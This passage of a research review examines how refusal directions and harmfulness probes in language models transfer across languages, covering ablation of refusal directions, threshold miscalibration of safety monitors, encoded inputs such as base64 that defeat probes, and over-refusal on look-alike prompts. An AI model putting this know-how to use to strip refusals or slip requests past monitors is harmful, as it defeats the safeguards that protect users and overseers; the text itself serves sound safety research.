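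The normalised effect is also unstable when the model refuses few prompts. It refused only about 46 of the 572 prompts in Tajik, so a few changed answers can shift the result considerably. The 95% interval for compliance in Bashkir after removing the Belarusian direction is 0.869 to 0.921, which corresponds to normalised effects between −0.08 and 0.35 if the baseline is exact. The formula also exaggerates drops in compliance. Its maximum is 1, but its minimum for Bashkir is −0.879 / 0.121 ≈ −7.3, so an effect of −1.30 is a drop of only 16 percentage points.

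The procedure itself may have contributed to the failure of the Bashkir and Tajik directions. With so few refusals, few harmful prompts could pass the refusal-score filter, and the validation set had few refusals for any candidate direction to remove. A direction chosen under these conditions is likely to be noisy.

The choice of layer may matter too. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine about −0.01). But Bashkir aligned best with English at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25, so a comparison at layer 30 alone would have missed both peaks.

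Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 0.25 to 0.01 in Belarusian, but only from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik fell by about half, as it did for Yoruba in Gemma. Adding more of the direction might have reduced it further, since Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages needed more of a direction before refusals peaked.

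These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three languages tested, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones. Some apparent failures could therefore come from requests that no longer made sense after translation.

### How much of the English direction remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about the African languages Twi, Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each that better fitted local culture and usage. The researchers measured activations at the final input token without changing them.

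Let r be the mean activation on harmful English prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, and let q be the same difference in another language. Oppong and colleagues define the retained component as

(r·q) / (r·r) × 100%.

If the two differences are identical, the result is 100%. If they are at right angles it is zero, and if they point in partly opposite directions it is negative. The fraction can also be written as

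cos(r, q) × ‖q‖ / ‖r‖,

so it is low if the directions diverge or if the difference in the other language is short.

These are the results at layer 16:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Swahili | Amharic | Amharic, culturally adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | 27.3% | −7.4% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.1% | −1.2% | 0.5% |

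Eleven of the twelve combinations of language and model retained less than 10%. Swahili in Llama retained 27.3% for literal translations and 27.7% for adapted ones. Llama also refused harmful requests more reliably in Swahili than in the other three languages, according to the native speakers who examined its answers.

Some of the loss occurs because the Amharic differences were shorter than the English ones. Dividing the retained component by the cosine shows that Llama's Amharic difference was about half as long as its English one, so it could have retained at most 51% even if the two had been parallel. The limits for Mistral and Qwen are 29% and 28%. Direction accounts for more of the loss, because the Amharic cosines were close to zero or negative.

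### Why a low figure can be misleading

The English direction can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when the retained component is low, if scores vary little within each group. Suppose the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores is 10 in English and 1 in Amharic, so the retained component is 10%. If the Amharic scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC is 0.92. With a standard deviation of 5, it falls to 0.56.

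Negative values are more serious, since they mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. But this could be a result of how Oppong and colleagues built their comparison. The harmless English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the others from multilingual instruction datasets. The difference q therefore contains both harmfulness and any difference in style or subject between the datasets:

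q = harmfulness + dataset difference.

If harmfulness alone retained 40% of the English direction and the dataset difference contributed −45%, the total would be −5%. The English difference r may also contain its own dataset difference. PolyRefuse largely avoids this problem by translating the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language.

The choice of layer could also matter, as it did for Bashkir. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama and Mistral and slightly past halfway through Qwen. Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. Their direction, derived from ten high-resource languages, ranked harmful Amharic prompts above harmless ones much more often than chance.

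A retained component of zero, even at the best layer, would show only that the English direction doesn't work in the other language. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts differed by (10, 0) in English and (0, 10) in Amharic, the English direction would not separate the Amharic prompts, but a probe trained on Amharic examples still could.

Oppong and colleagues also trained a probe on English, and in Qwen and Mistral it sometimes classified harmful Amharic prompts as unsafe with high confidence. They consider this insufficient evidence of transfer, because the probe could be responding to something broader than the English refusal direction. A high score on harmful prompts is also weak evidence of transfer unless harmless prompts in the same language score lower.

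The researchers looked for a link to behaviour by calculating the probability that each model would begin with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1% across the four languages. The retained component did not predict the differences between languages very well. Hausa retained almost none of it but had the highest refusal probability, at 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for each of the others. This measure also gives shorter phrases higher scores and misses refusals in the wrong language.

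In Amharic, Qwen sometimes corrupted the script or answered in Chinese, while Mistral repeated strings that were not real Amharic words. Oppong and colleagues warn that heavy splitting probably distorted the activations before any safety mechanism could act on them. Splitting cannot fully explain the low retention, since Twi, Hausa and Swahili use Latin letters and mostly scored just as poorly.

### Non-Latin scripts without heavy splitting

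The results look very different in a model built for the languages tested. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian model whose tokenizer uses relatively few tokens for Indian scripts. They translated 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for these languages had an average cosine of 0.90 with the English direction and 0.95 with one another. The English difference had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the others. By Oppong and colleagues' formula, the Indian languages would retain roughly 53% to 60% of the English direction. A non-Latin script evidently doesn't keep the directions from aligning when the model knows the language and the tokenizer handles the script well, though the experiment cannot separate the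 effects of those two conditions.

Kompella and Mahajan also found that harmfulness and refusal had different directions. They calculated the refusal direction from activations when the model refused and when it complied, rather than from harmful and harmless prompts. The two directions were almost at right angles in every language, with cosines no larger than about 0.15 at layer 11.

Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 as the model generated each token made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random vector of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time. The separately calculated refusal direction had almost no effect. In a comparison of layers, the effect of the harmfulness direction fell from 93% at layer 8 to 29% at layer 14, so it again depended heavily on where researchers intervened.

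This distinction makes it harder to compare Wang and colleagues' results with Oppong and colleagues'. Both groups calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and called it a refusal direction. But Wang and colleagues tested many candidates and kept the one that most affected refusals, while Oppong and colleagues simply used the difference at a fixed layer. Oppong and colleagues' vector is closer to a harmfulness direction, and its effect on refusal is unknown.

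### What "universal" can mean

The best-supported reading of "universal" is that a direction from English affects refusals in every other language. Removing the English direction eliminated most refusals even in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, although the models already refused few requests in those languages.

Ivanova's results and the Yoruba results contradict the other possible reading, that a direction from any language works in all the others. Directions from German, Chinese, Thai, Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred well, so the source need not be English or use Latin letters. But the model must refuse often enough in the source language for researchers to find a direction. There is no sharp cutoff, since Belarusian worked as a source with 25% compliance, not much above the 21% for Thai in Qwen2.5 7B.

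The evidence is weakest for a refusal direction that has the same effect in every language. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested publicly available versions of Llama 3.1 with the refusal direction removed. The 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 81% of harmful requests in English and 89% in Polish, but only 50% in German and Lithuanian. The 8-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 26% in German.

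All 12 languages in that test use Latin letters, and German has far more text online than Lithuanian, so neither script nor a shortage of text explains the pattern. Wang and colleagues found much more uniform results, but they counted compliance rather than harmful answers and used different prompts. The model may matter too, since Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that safety features were closely tied to language in the late layers of Llama and Qwen but mostly separate from it in Gemma.

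None of these versions of universality has been tested much on heavily split scripts. The removal tests by Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Krasnodębska and colleagues together cover 23 languages, none written in the Ge'ez, Burmese, Khmer or Telugu script. Aziz and colleagues intervened in Amharic, Burmese and Khmer, but they added their direction to strengthen refusal and removed it only from prompts that a classifier judged harmless. They therefore did not test whether removing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Arabic, one of the non-Latin languages in PolyRefuse, averages only 2.3 tokens per word in Llama 3 and 2.2 in Qwen2.5, according to *FineWeb2*. Bashkir and Tajik use Cyrillic letters, most of which also appear in Russian. By contrast, Somide reports 11.9 tokens per Amharic word in Llama 3.1 and 6.5 in Qwen 3.

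Amharic is therefore the only heavily split language in Oppong and colleagues' study, and they did not test whether changing the activations affected the model's answers. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) proposes adding English directions to activations in Amharic, Telugu and Swahili to see whether this helps separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording. It also suggests retraining the tokenizer to use fewer tokens for these languages, which would test whether heavy splitting weakens the harmfulness signal at the final token.

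## Harmfulness probes: ranking and threshold

A probe can be useful even in a language where the model rarely refuses, because another system can block the requests the probe flags. But like the hypothetical Telugu monitor, a probe can rank prompts correctly and still miss the harmful ones if its threshold is too high.

### A worked example

Suppose a probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful prompts average 4 and harmless ones 0, and the developer sets the threshold T at 2. In another language, the averages are 1.5 and −1.5. Let μ₁ be the harmful average, μ₀ the harmless average, and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Then

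share of harmful prompts flagged = Φ(μ₁ − T)

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √2).

The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between one harmful and one harmless score.

| | English, T = 2 | Other language, T = 2 | Other language, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 97.7% | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 2.3% | 0.02% | 6.7% |

The English threshold misses more than two thirds of harmful prompts in the other language, although AUROC has barely fallen. The midpoint between the groups dropped from 2 to 0, and the gap between them shrank from 4 to 3. The lower midpoint causes most of the misses. If the gap had shrunk around the old midpoint, the English threshold would still have caught 93.3% of harmful prompts.

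The failure is also easy to overlook because the monitor raises almost no false alarms in the second language. This could look like good performance if nobody tests the monitor on harmful prompts.

Developers often choose a threshold by fixing the share of harmless prompts they are willing to flag. At 1%, the English threshold would be 2.33, which catches 95% of harmful prompts in English and 20% in the other language. Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in the other language raises the share of harmful prompts caught there from 20% to 75%. This requires only harmless text in that language.

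### Rankings that survive and thresholds that don't

The share of harmless prompts that a fixed threshold flags can also change for reasons unrelated to language. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while updating the language model. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst of 18 tests, that rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18. If the harmless prompts' scores were normally distributed and kept the same spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause that rise.

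The prompts stayed the same in those tests, whereas a new language changes the input. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests input changes that preserve meaning, and again F1 at a fixed threshold fell more than AUROC. But encoding all the prompts in base64, which turns text into seemingly random letters and digits, was a large enough change to destroy the ranking too, and the scores no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Heavily split text could in principle cause either problem.

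Such shifts matter in commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes are a useful addition to other classifiers for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, but that unfamiliar kinds of input remain difficult to handle.

The clearest comparison across languages concerns mathematics rather than harm. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, then tested them on translations into nine languages, including Telugu and Thai. On Qwen3 4B, a probe trained only in English averaged an AUROC of 0.729 in the other languages, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. But its predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the probes trained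 in each language. A probe trained on the same number of prompts spread over ten languages was off by 4.3 points.

Rescaling the English probe's predictions reduced the error only to 9.9 points. One reason may be that Paganelli and colleagues fitted the correction to all the languages together, so it couldn't remove a shift that differed between Telugu and French. Predicting whether Qwen solves a problem is also harder to calibrate than predicting harmfulness. Qwen solved 72% of the problems in English and 32% in Telugu, so the correct prediction changed with the language, whereas a request for a bomb recipe is harmful in both.

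### Harmful requests in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues ran the most relevant test of harmfulness scores. They used Google Translate to extend PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by share of Common Crawl pages. The low-resource group, whose languages each have less than 0.1% of pages, contains Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, as well as Swahili and Yoruba, which use Latin letters. Telugu is not among the 23.

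On average, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful prompts, with the rate for harmless ones in brackets.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2.0%) | 92.7% (0.4%) |
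| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Burmese | 29.5% (8.4%) | 54.9% (3.8%) | 40.2% (8.0%) |
| Khmer | 31.1% (7.0%) | 74.3% (5.4%) | 44.8% (5.2%) |
| Sinhala | 41.4% (11.6%) | 67.0% (5.8%) | 40.9% (4.8%) |

In Amharic, Qwen refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones, so its few refusals depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. Gemma did much better in Amharic but refused only 55% of harmful Burmese prompts.

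The language model that judged the responses had instructions to count garbled text or text in the wrong language as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined the request, so these rates don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers. This could matter for Qwen in Amharic, where Oppong and colleagues saw corrupted script and answers in Chinese. The judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a 600-response sample, and on 88% of the Burmese responses in it. Most of its errors were non-refusals that it counted as refusals.

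To test whether the models had detected the harm, Aziz and colleagues scored each prompt along the direction they had computed from ten high-resource languages. In those languages, removing this direction at the best layer nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen and cut them below 15% in the other two models. The same direction ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. The AUROC was high even in some languages where the model refused few harmful prompts.

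They conclude that in many failures in low-resource languages, the model represents the harm but doesn't act on it. The ranking supports this, and AUROC is computed from the prompts' original labels, so the judge's errors don't affect it. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, an English-trained probe's AUROC on Amharic fell from 0.977 to 0.561 when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

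Recalibrating the threshold would not by itself produce a dependable monitor in a language where the probe's AUROC is 0.85. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC means their averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold set for that language to flag 1% of harmless prompts would then catch only about 19% of harmful ones. A threshold halfway between the averages would catch 77% but also flag 23% of harmless prompts.

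In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages also scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. This is the downward shift in the worked example. It affects any external monitor, and it also affects the model's own refusals if the model refuses only when the signal is strong enough.

### Moving the threshold with a few examples

Aziz and colleagues then measured how many labelled examples it takes to correct the threshold. For each low-resource language, they kept the high-resource direction and chose the threshold with the best F1 on a few harmful and harmless prompts. One or two examples of each kind often improved F1 on new prompts, especially in Qwen and Llama, whose original thresholds were often badly placed.

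The worked example shows why a few prompts from the second language can help. A threshold halfway between the scores of one harmful and one harmless prompt, picked at random from that language, catches on average 89% of harmful prompts and flags 11% of harmless ones. The English threshold catches 31% of harmful prompts, and the ideal midpoint catches 93%.

Estimating a new direction takes more data than adjusting a threshold, because a direction has thousands of entries and a threshold is a single number. A direction computed for the low-resource language from the same few examples usually did worse than the high-resource direction with a recalibrated threshold.

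A developer who wants few false alarms needs more examples than these results suggest. With 32 harmless prompts, the highest score only roughly marks the top 3%, so counting scores can't show where the top 1% begins. The developer could instead set the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, assuming a normal distribution. With 32 examples, a threshold set this way to flag 1% of harmless prompts would typically flag between 0.4% and 2.4%. Shire and Kim offer some support for this approach, since the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores explained most of the threshold drift they observed.

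The harmless examples also have to be free of harmful prompts. With 1,000 examples and a 1% false-positive target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. Shire and Kim found that replacing 1% of the examples with high-scoring harmful prompts reduced the share of harmful prompts the monitor flagged to at most 1.7%. Mislabelled examples could have a similar effect, and a developer who can't read Khmer may not notice them.

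Calibration examples from a different low-resource language sometimes work almost as well as examples from the same language. When Aziz and colleagues calibrated a classifier on one such language and tested it on another, Gemma's F1 averaged 0.908, compared with 0.912 when the two languages were the same. Llama's averages were 0.628 and 0.804. They found no consistent pattern by script or language family.

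### From detection to refusal

Aziz and colleagues also used the classifier to change the model's behaviour, without retraining the model. Their method has five steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, at the layer where removing the pooled direction most reduces refusals.
2. Find ten perpendicular axes that span these directions, and describe each prompt by its ten coordinates along them. This ten-dimensional subspace keeps differences between the languages' directions that averaging would discard.
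3. Fit a logistic regression to those coordinates, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per high-resource language plus 32 of each in the target language.
4. Choose a threshold for the classifier's score from the training examples.
5. As the model generates its answer, add the pooled direction v to h if the classifier judged the prompt harmful, and remove v from h if it judged the prompt harmless.

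The last step, called conditional steering, adds v once the method has classified a prompt as harmful. To set λ, the amount of v to add, Aziz and colleagues take the score that a quarter of harmful prompts in high-resource languages exceed and subtract the score that a quarter of harmless ones fall below. In the worked example, λ would be about 5.3, which would raise the score of a typical harmful prompt in the second language from 1.5 to 6.8, well past the English average of 4.

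The researchers measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Average selectivity in the six low-resource languages rose from 34.0 to 54.5 percentage points. Refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. Two earlier steering methods, given the same examples, scored 33.6 and 6.8 points.

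The table shows each model's selectivity before any change, with the method trained only on high-resource languages, and with the target-language examples added.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.0 → 17.1 → 21.8 | 58.3 → 71.7 → 75.2 | 2.8 → 2.9 → 23.9 |
| Burmese | 21.1 → 38.2 → 40.2 | 51.1 → 77.2 → 79.3 | 32.2 → 25.8 → 39.5 |
| Khmer | 24.1 → 47.0 → 58.7 | 68.9 → 79.8 → 82.7 | 39.6 → 21.7 → 53.4 |
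| Sinhala | 29.8 → 44.4 → 49.1 | 61.2 → 76.6 → 82.2 | 36.1 → 26.7 → 56.2 |

Most of the improvement in Qwen and Gemma came without any examples in the target language. In some cases, refusals of harmless prompts also increased, as in Sinhala, where Qwen's rate rose from 11.6% to 25.6%.

Aziz and colleagues report that the method preserved the models' general abilities, based on a multiple-choice knowledge test. But before the intervention, Qwen scored 26.2% and Gemma 23.1% on the test in Amharic, about what guessing would give with four options, so it could hardly have detected damage to the models' Amharic. The test doesn't include Burmese or Khmer.

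### Failures that remain

Without target-language examples, the method lowered Llama's average selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 and its refusal of harmful Khmer prompts from 44.8% to 25.3%. The fifth step is probably the cause. If the threshold is too high for Khmer, the classifier labels harmful prompts as harmless, and the method then removes the direction that helps the model refuse. A misplaced threshold in a monitor only misses a request, but here it can stop the model from refusing a prompt it would otherwise have refused. With 32 target-language examples of each kind, Llama's selectivity rose to 41.5.

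The classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered after the full intervention, so most of Qwen's remaining failures were not classifier errors. The share was 50.3% in Llama and only 6.3% in Gemma, where nearly all the remaining failures were classifier errors.

In the most extreme example, Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts in Qwen, but the model refused only 32.2%. Moving the threshold further would achieve little, because adding the direction failed to produce a refusal in most of the flagged cases. In Burmese, by contrast, classifier errors accounted for 89% of Qwen's remaining failures. A developer would therefore need different repairs for these two heavily split scripts, even in the same model.

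Qwen may lack whatever normally turns the harmfulness signal into an Amharic refusal, or the added direction may have been too weak. The classifier flagged 52% of the harmful Amharic prompts without the model refusing them. Some of those responses may also have been nonsense, which the judge would usually count as a non-refusal. The reason doesn't matter for a monitor that blocks requests itself, since it can act on the classifier's flag alone.

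Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers translated into languages including Thai, Bengali and Swahili. The best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933, so the method doesn't depend on machine translation of the harmful prompts. But the harmless prompts came from PolyRefuse, and differences between the two datasets may have made the harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart. No equivalent test covers Amharic, Burmese, Khmer or Sinhala.

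### Harm missed, or too weak to trigger refusal

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) also distinguish models that miss harm from models that detect it but don't refuse. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they wrote a harmless counterpart by replacing only the harmful phrases, and reviewers checked that the sentence kept its structure and length. This controls for wording much better than comparing harmful requests with unrelated instructions.

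For ordinary translations, a separate probe was trained in each language, so its AUROC shows whether the model separates harmful from harmless prompts in that language, not whether an English probe would work there. AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in all but the lowest of the four resource groups, including in Swahili, where Qwen complied with 96% of harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUROC fell close to 0.5 in the late layers.

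They describe refusal as a threshold on the score along an English refusal direction r:

refuse if r·h > τ.

A prompt can then carry a clear harmfulness signal that still falls below τ, which Ifebi and colleagues call subthreshold activation. They consider this the main failure in languages such as Swahili, while in the lowest group the harmfulness signal itself breaks down. They never observed the model suppressing a refusal when the signal was strong enough.

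Along the main refusal direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts fell from 9.7 in English to 5.3 in the other languages for Qwen (55% of the English gap), from 6.1 to 3.8 for Aya (62%), and from 2.8 to 0.75 for Llama (27%). The gap was close to zero in the lowest group in all three models.

The boundary between the two kinds of failure is partly a convention, because Ifebi and colleagues set τ at 0.95 for every model. Llama's English gap is less than a third of Qwen's, so the same cutoff is probably much stricter for one model than for the other.

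Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the English probe's direction and those of the probes for other languages. An angle of 0° means that two probes use the same direction, and 90° means that their directions are unrelated. The angles were 40° to 65° for other high-resource languages and 85° to 90° for the lowest-resource group. Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions, but a difference in methods may explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues subtracted average activations, while Ifebi and colleagues used the weights of logistic regressions. With 770 prompts per language and 4,096 numbers in each of Llama's activation vectors, many sets of weights can separate the prompts equally well, so two probes may have very different weights even if one direction would work in both languages.

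The Yoruba results also differ from those of Aziz and colleagues, who found AUROCs well above chance in every low-resource language, including Yoruba. The closely matched harmless prompts may explain part of the difference. Layer depth may explain another part, since Aziz and colleagues probed middle layers and Yoruba's AUROC fell towards chance only in late layers.

All five languages in the lowest group of *Minionese* use Latin letters, and none of the study's 18 languages uses the Ge'ez, Burmese, Khmer or Telugu script. The study therefore shows that a harmfulness signal can break down even in languages written in Latin letters, but not whether heavy splitting weakens it further.

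### Probes trained on many languages

Developers can also train a probe on many languages. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the other harmfulness studies. The published version of the paper calls the method *MULTIGUARD* (2025).

The method begins by looking for a layer that represents translations alike. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the model's vectors for English sentences and l₁, l₂ and so on are those for their translations, the score for a layer is

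U = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j.

The second term matters because a layer might give all sentences similar vectors regardless of their meaning. U was highest at layer 57 of 81. On four toxicity datasets, a classifier at that layer averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer.

Verma, Hines and colleagues translated 2,800 English prompts into 52 other languages and 20 ciphers, which are artificial encodings of English. They trained a small neural network on about half of these languages and ciphers and held out the rest. The training languages included Telugu, Thai, Tamil and Bengali, and the held-out languages included Amharic, Lao, Sinhala, Kannada and Gujarati. Burmese and Khmer were in neither group.

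OmniGuard's accuracy averaged 88.3% in high-resource languages and 85.6% in low-resource ones. PolyGuard, a separate language model trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages to classify harmful text, scored 94.5% and 79.2%. OmniGuard, which reads activations, was therefore less accurate in high-resource languages, but its accuracy fell by only 2.7 points in low-resource ones, compared with 15.3 for PolyGuard. On the held-out languages and ciphers, OmniGuard averaged 81.9%, against 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard with extra training on the same languages. Twelve of the 36 held-out items were ciphers, so this average is weak evidence of accuracy in Amharic or Lao.

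Some of OmniGuard's advantage may come from where its threshold is set rather than from how well it ranks prompts. Five of the seven translated benchmarks evidently contain only harmful prompts, since a classifier that flagged almost nothing scored about 0% on them and about 50% on the other two. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100% on those five. OmniGuard beat PolyGuard by at least 18 points on each of them, but PolyGuard scored between one and two points higher on the two benchmarks that also contain harmless text. Without AUROCs or separate false-alarm rates, we cannot tell how much better OmniGuard ranks prompts.

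The probe's accuracy also tended to be higher in languages where Llama was better at classifying sentiment. Verma, Hines and colleagues accept that the probe may fail if the model doesn't understand a language. But the probe sometimes did fairly well in languages where Llama's sentiment classification was close to guessing.

Aziz and colleagues compared OmniGuard with their own simpler classifier on the six low-resource languages, giving both the same training data. Their classifier did about as well or better, especially in Qwen. OmniGuard averages activations over every token, so in a byte-split prompt much of its input comes from positions where a word is still incomplete. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this averaging, because the two methods also use different layers and classifiers.

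## Harder tests for probes: look-alike prompts and reading position

Most AUROCs in the multilingual studies come from comparing harmful requests with ordinary instructions, such as a request for a recipe. The two groups usually come from different datasets, so they differ in length, phrasing and subject as well as in harm. A probe can score well by detecting any of these differences.

### Surface cues

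Researchers often pair AdvBench, a set of harmful English instructions, with Alpaca, a set of everyday ones. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out that AdvBench prompts all end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't. A rule that checked only the last character would separate the two sets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before building any probes.

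Many other cues remain. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, also removed the punctuation, then trained two simple text classifiers on 100 prompts from each set. One used the frequencies of words and word pairs, the other those of short character sequences, and neither had access to a language model. On new prompts, they separated harmful from harmless with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. A probe with a similar AUROC may therefore be detecting little more than vocabulary.

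Some of these cues remain after translation. A long English prompt is usually still long in Amharic, and a translator normally replaces the English full stop with the Amharic one (።). A probe trained on English could therefore rank Amharic prompts well even if the model represented the meaning of only a few of the words.

### Matched prompts in English

To make the comparison harder, Schwarz assembled 450 pairs of English prompts. The prompts in each pair share a subject and have a similar form, but only one asks for something harmful. For example, one might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other for help adapting the program for an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed every one.

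Schwarz computed a harmfulness direction from AdvBench and Alpaca for each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. The thresholds still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. AUROC for the two text classifiers dropped almost to chance, at 0.535 and 0.567.

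Within a pair, the harmful prompt scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases. But a harmless question about malware could outscore a harmful request about a milder subject. The directions seem to have measured mainly how dangerous the subject was, and only to a lesser extent what the user wanted to do. Even when Schwarz chose the threshold using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33%.

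Probes trained on matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.98 or more in the three models Schwarz tested this way, so the activations did contain the missing distinction. Some of that performance may again come from wording, since a word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955.

### Look-alike prompts in ten languages

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection of look-alike prompts, and was built to find models that refuse too much. It has 250 harmless English questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. The collection also has 200 harmful questions, made by changing a few words of the harmless ones, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person.

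In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda tested whether probes trained on English work in nine other languages. They ran compressed versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on an easy set of prompts, which combines AdvBench and Alpaca, and a hard set, XSTest. Each set has 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Prompt length alone separates harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the hard one.

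Röttger and colleagues wrote the 200 XSTest contrasts as harmful prompts, but Balani and Panda's paper describes them as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. The error doesn't seem to affect the results, because Balani and Panda label these prompts as harmful.

For each set, they trained a logistic regression on the English activations at the final token of the chat template. They chose the layer that worked best in English and applied the probe to machine translations.

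| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, look-alike | Aya, easy | Aya, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
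| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy set, the English probe appears to work in every language. On XSTest it still works well in French, Spanish and Vietnamese, but in Amharic it does little better than guessing. Its performance drops about as much in Telugu as in Swahili, which uses Latin letters.

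Balani and Panda report 95% intervals in Qwen of 0.496 to 0.601 for Amharic, 0.666 to 0.899 for Telugu and 0.725 to 0.843 for Swahili. The Amharic interval includes chance (0.5). With 450 prompts, the usual formula gives about 0.04 either side of an AUROC of 0.79, so the Telugu interval is nearly three times as wide as expected. Balani and Panda don't explain why.

These differences in AUROC greatly affect how many harmful prompts the probe would catch. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with equal spread, and a developer sets a separate threshold for each language that flags 1% of the harmless look-alikes. With Qwen's AUROCs, the probe would catch about 87% of harmful prompts in French, 41% in Hindi, 12% in Telugu and 2% in Amharic.

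### Weaknesses in the design

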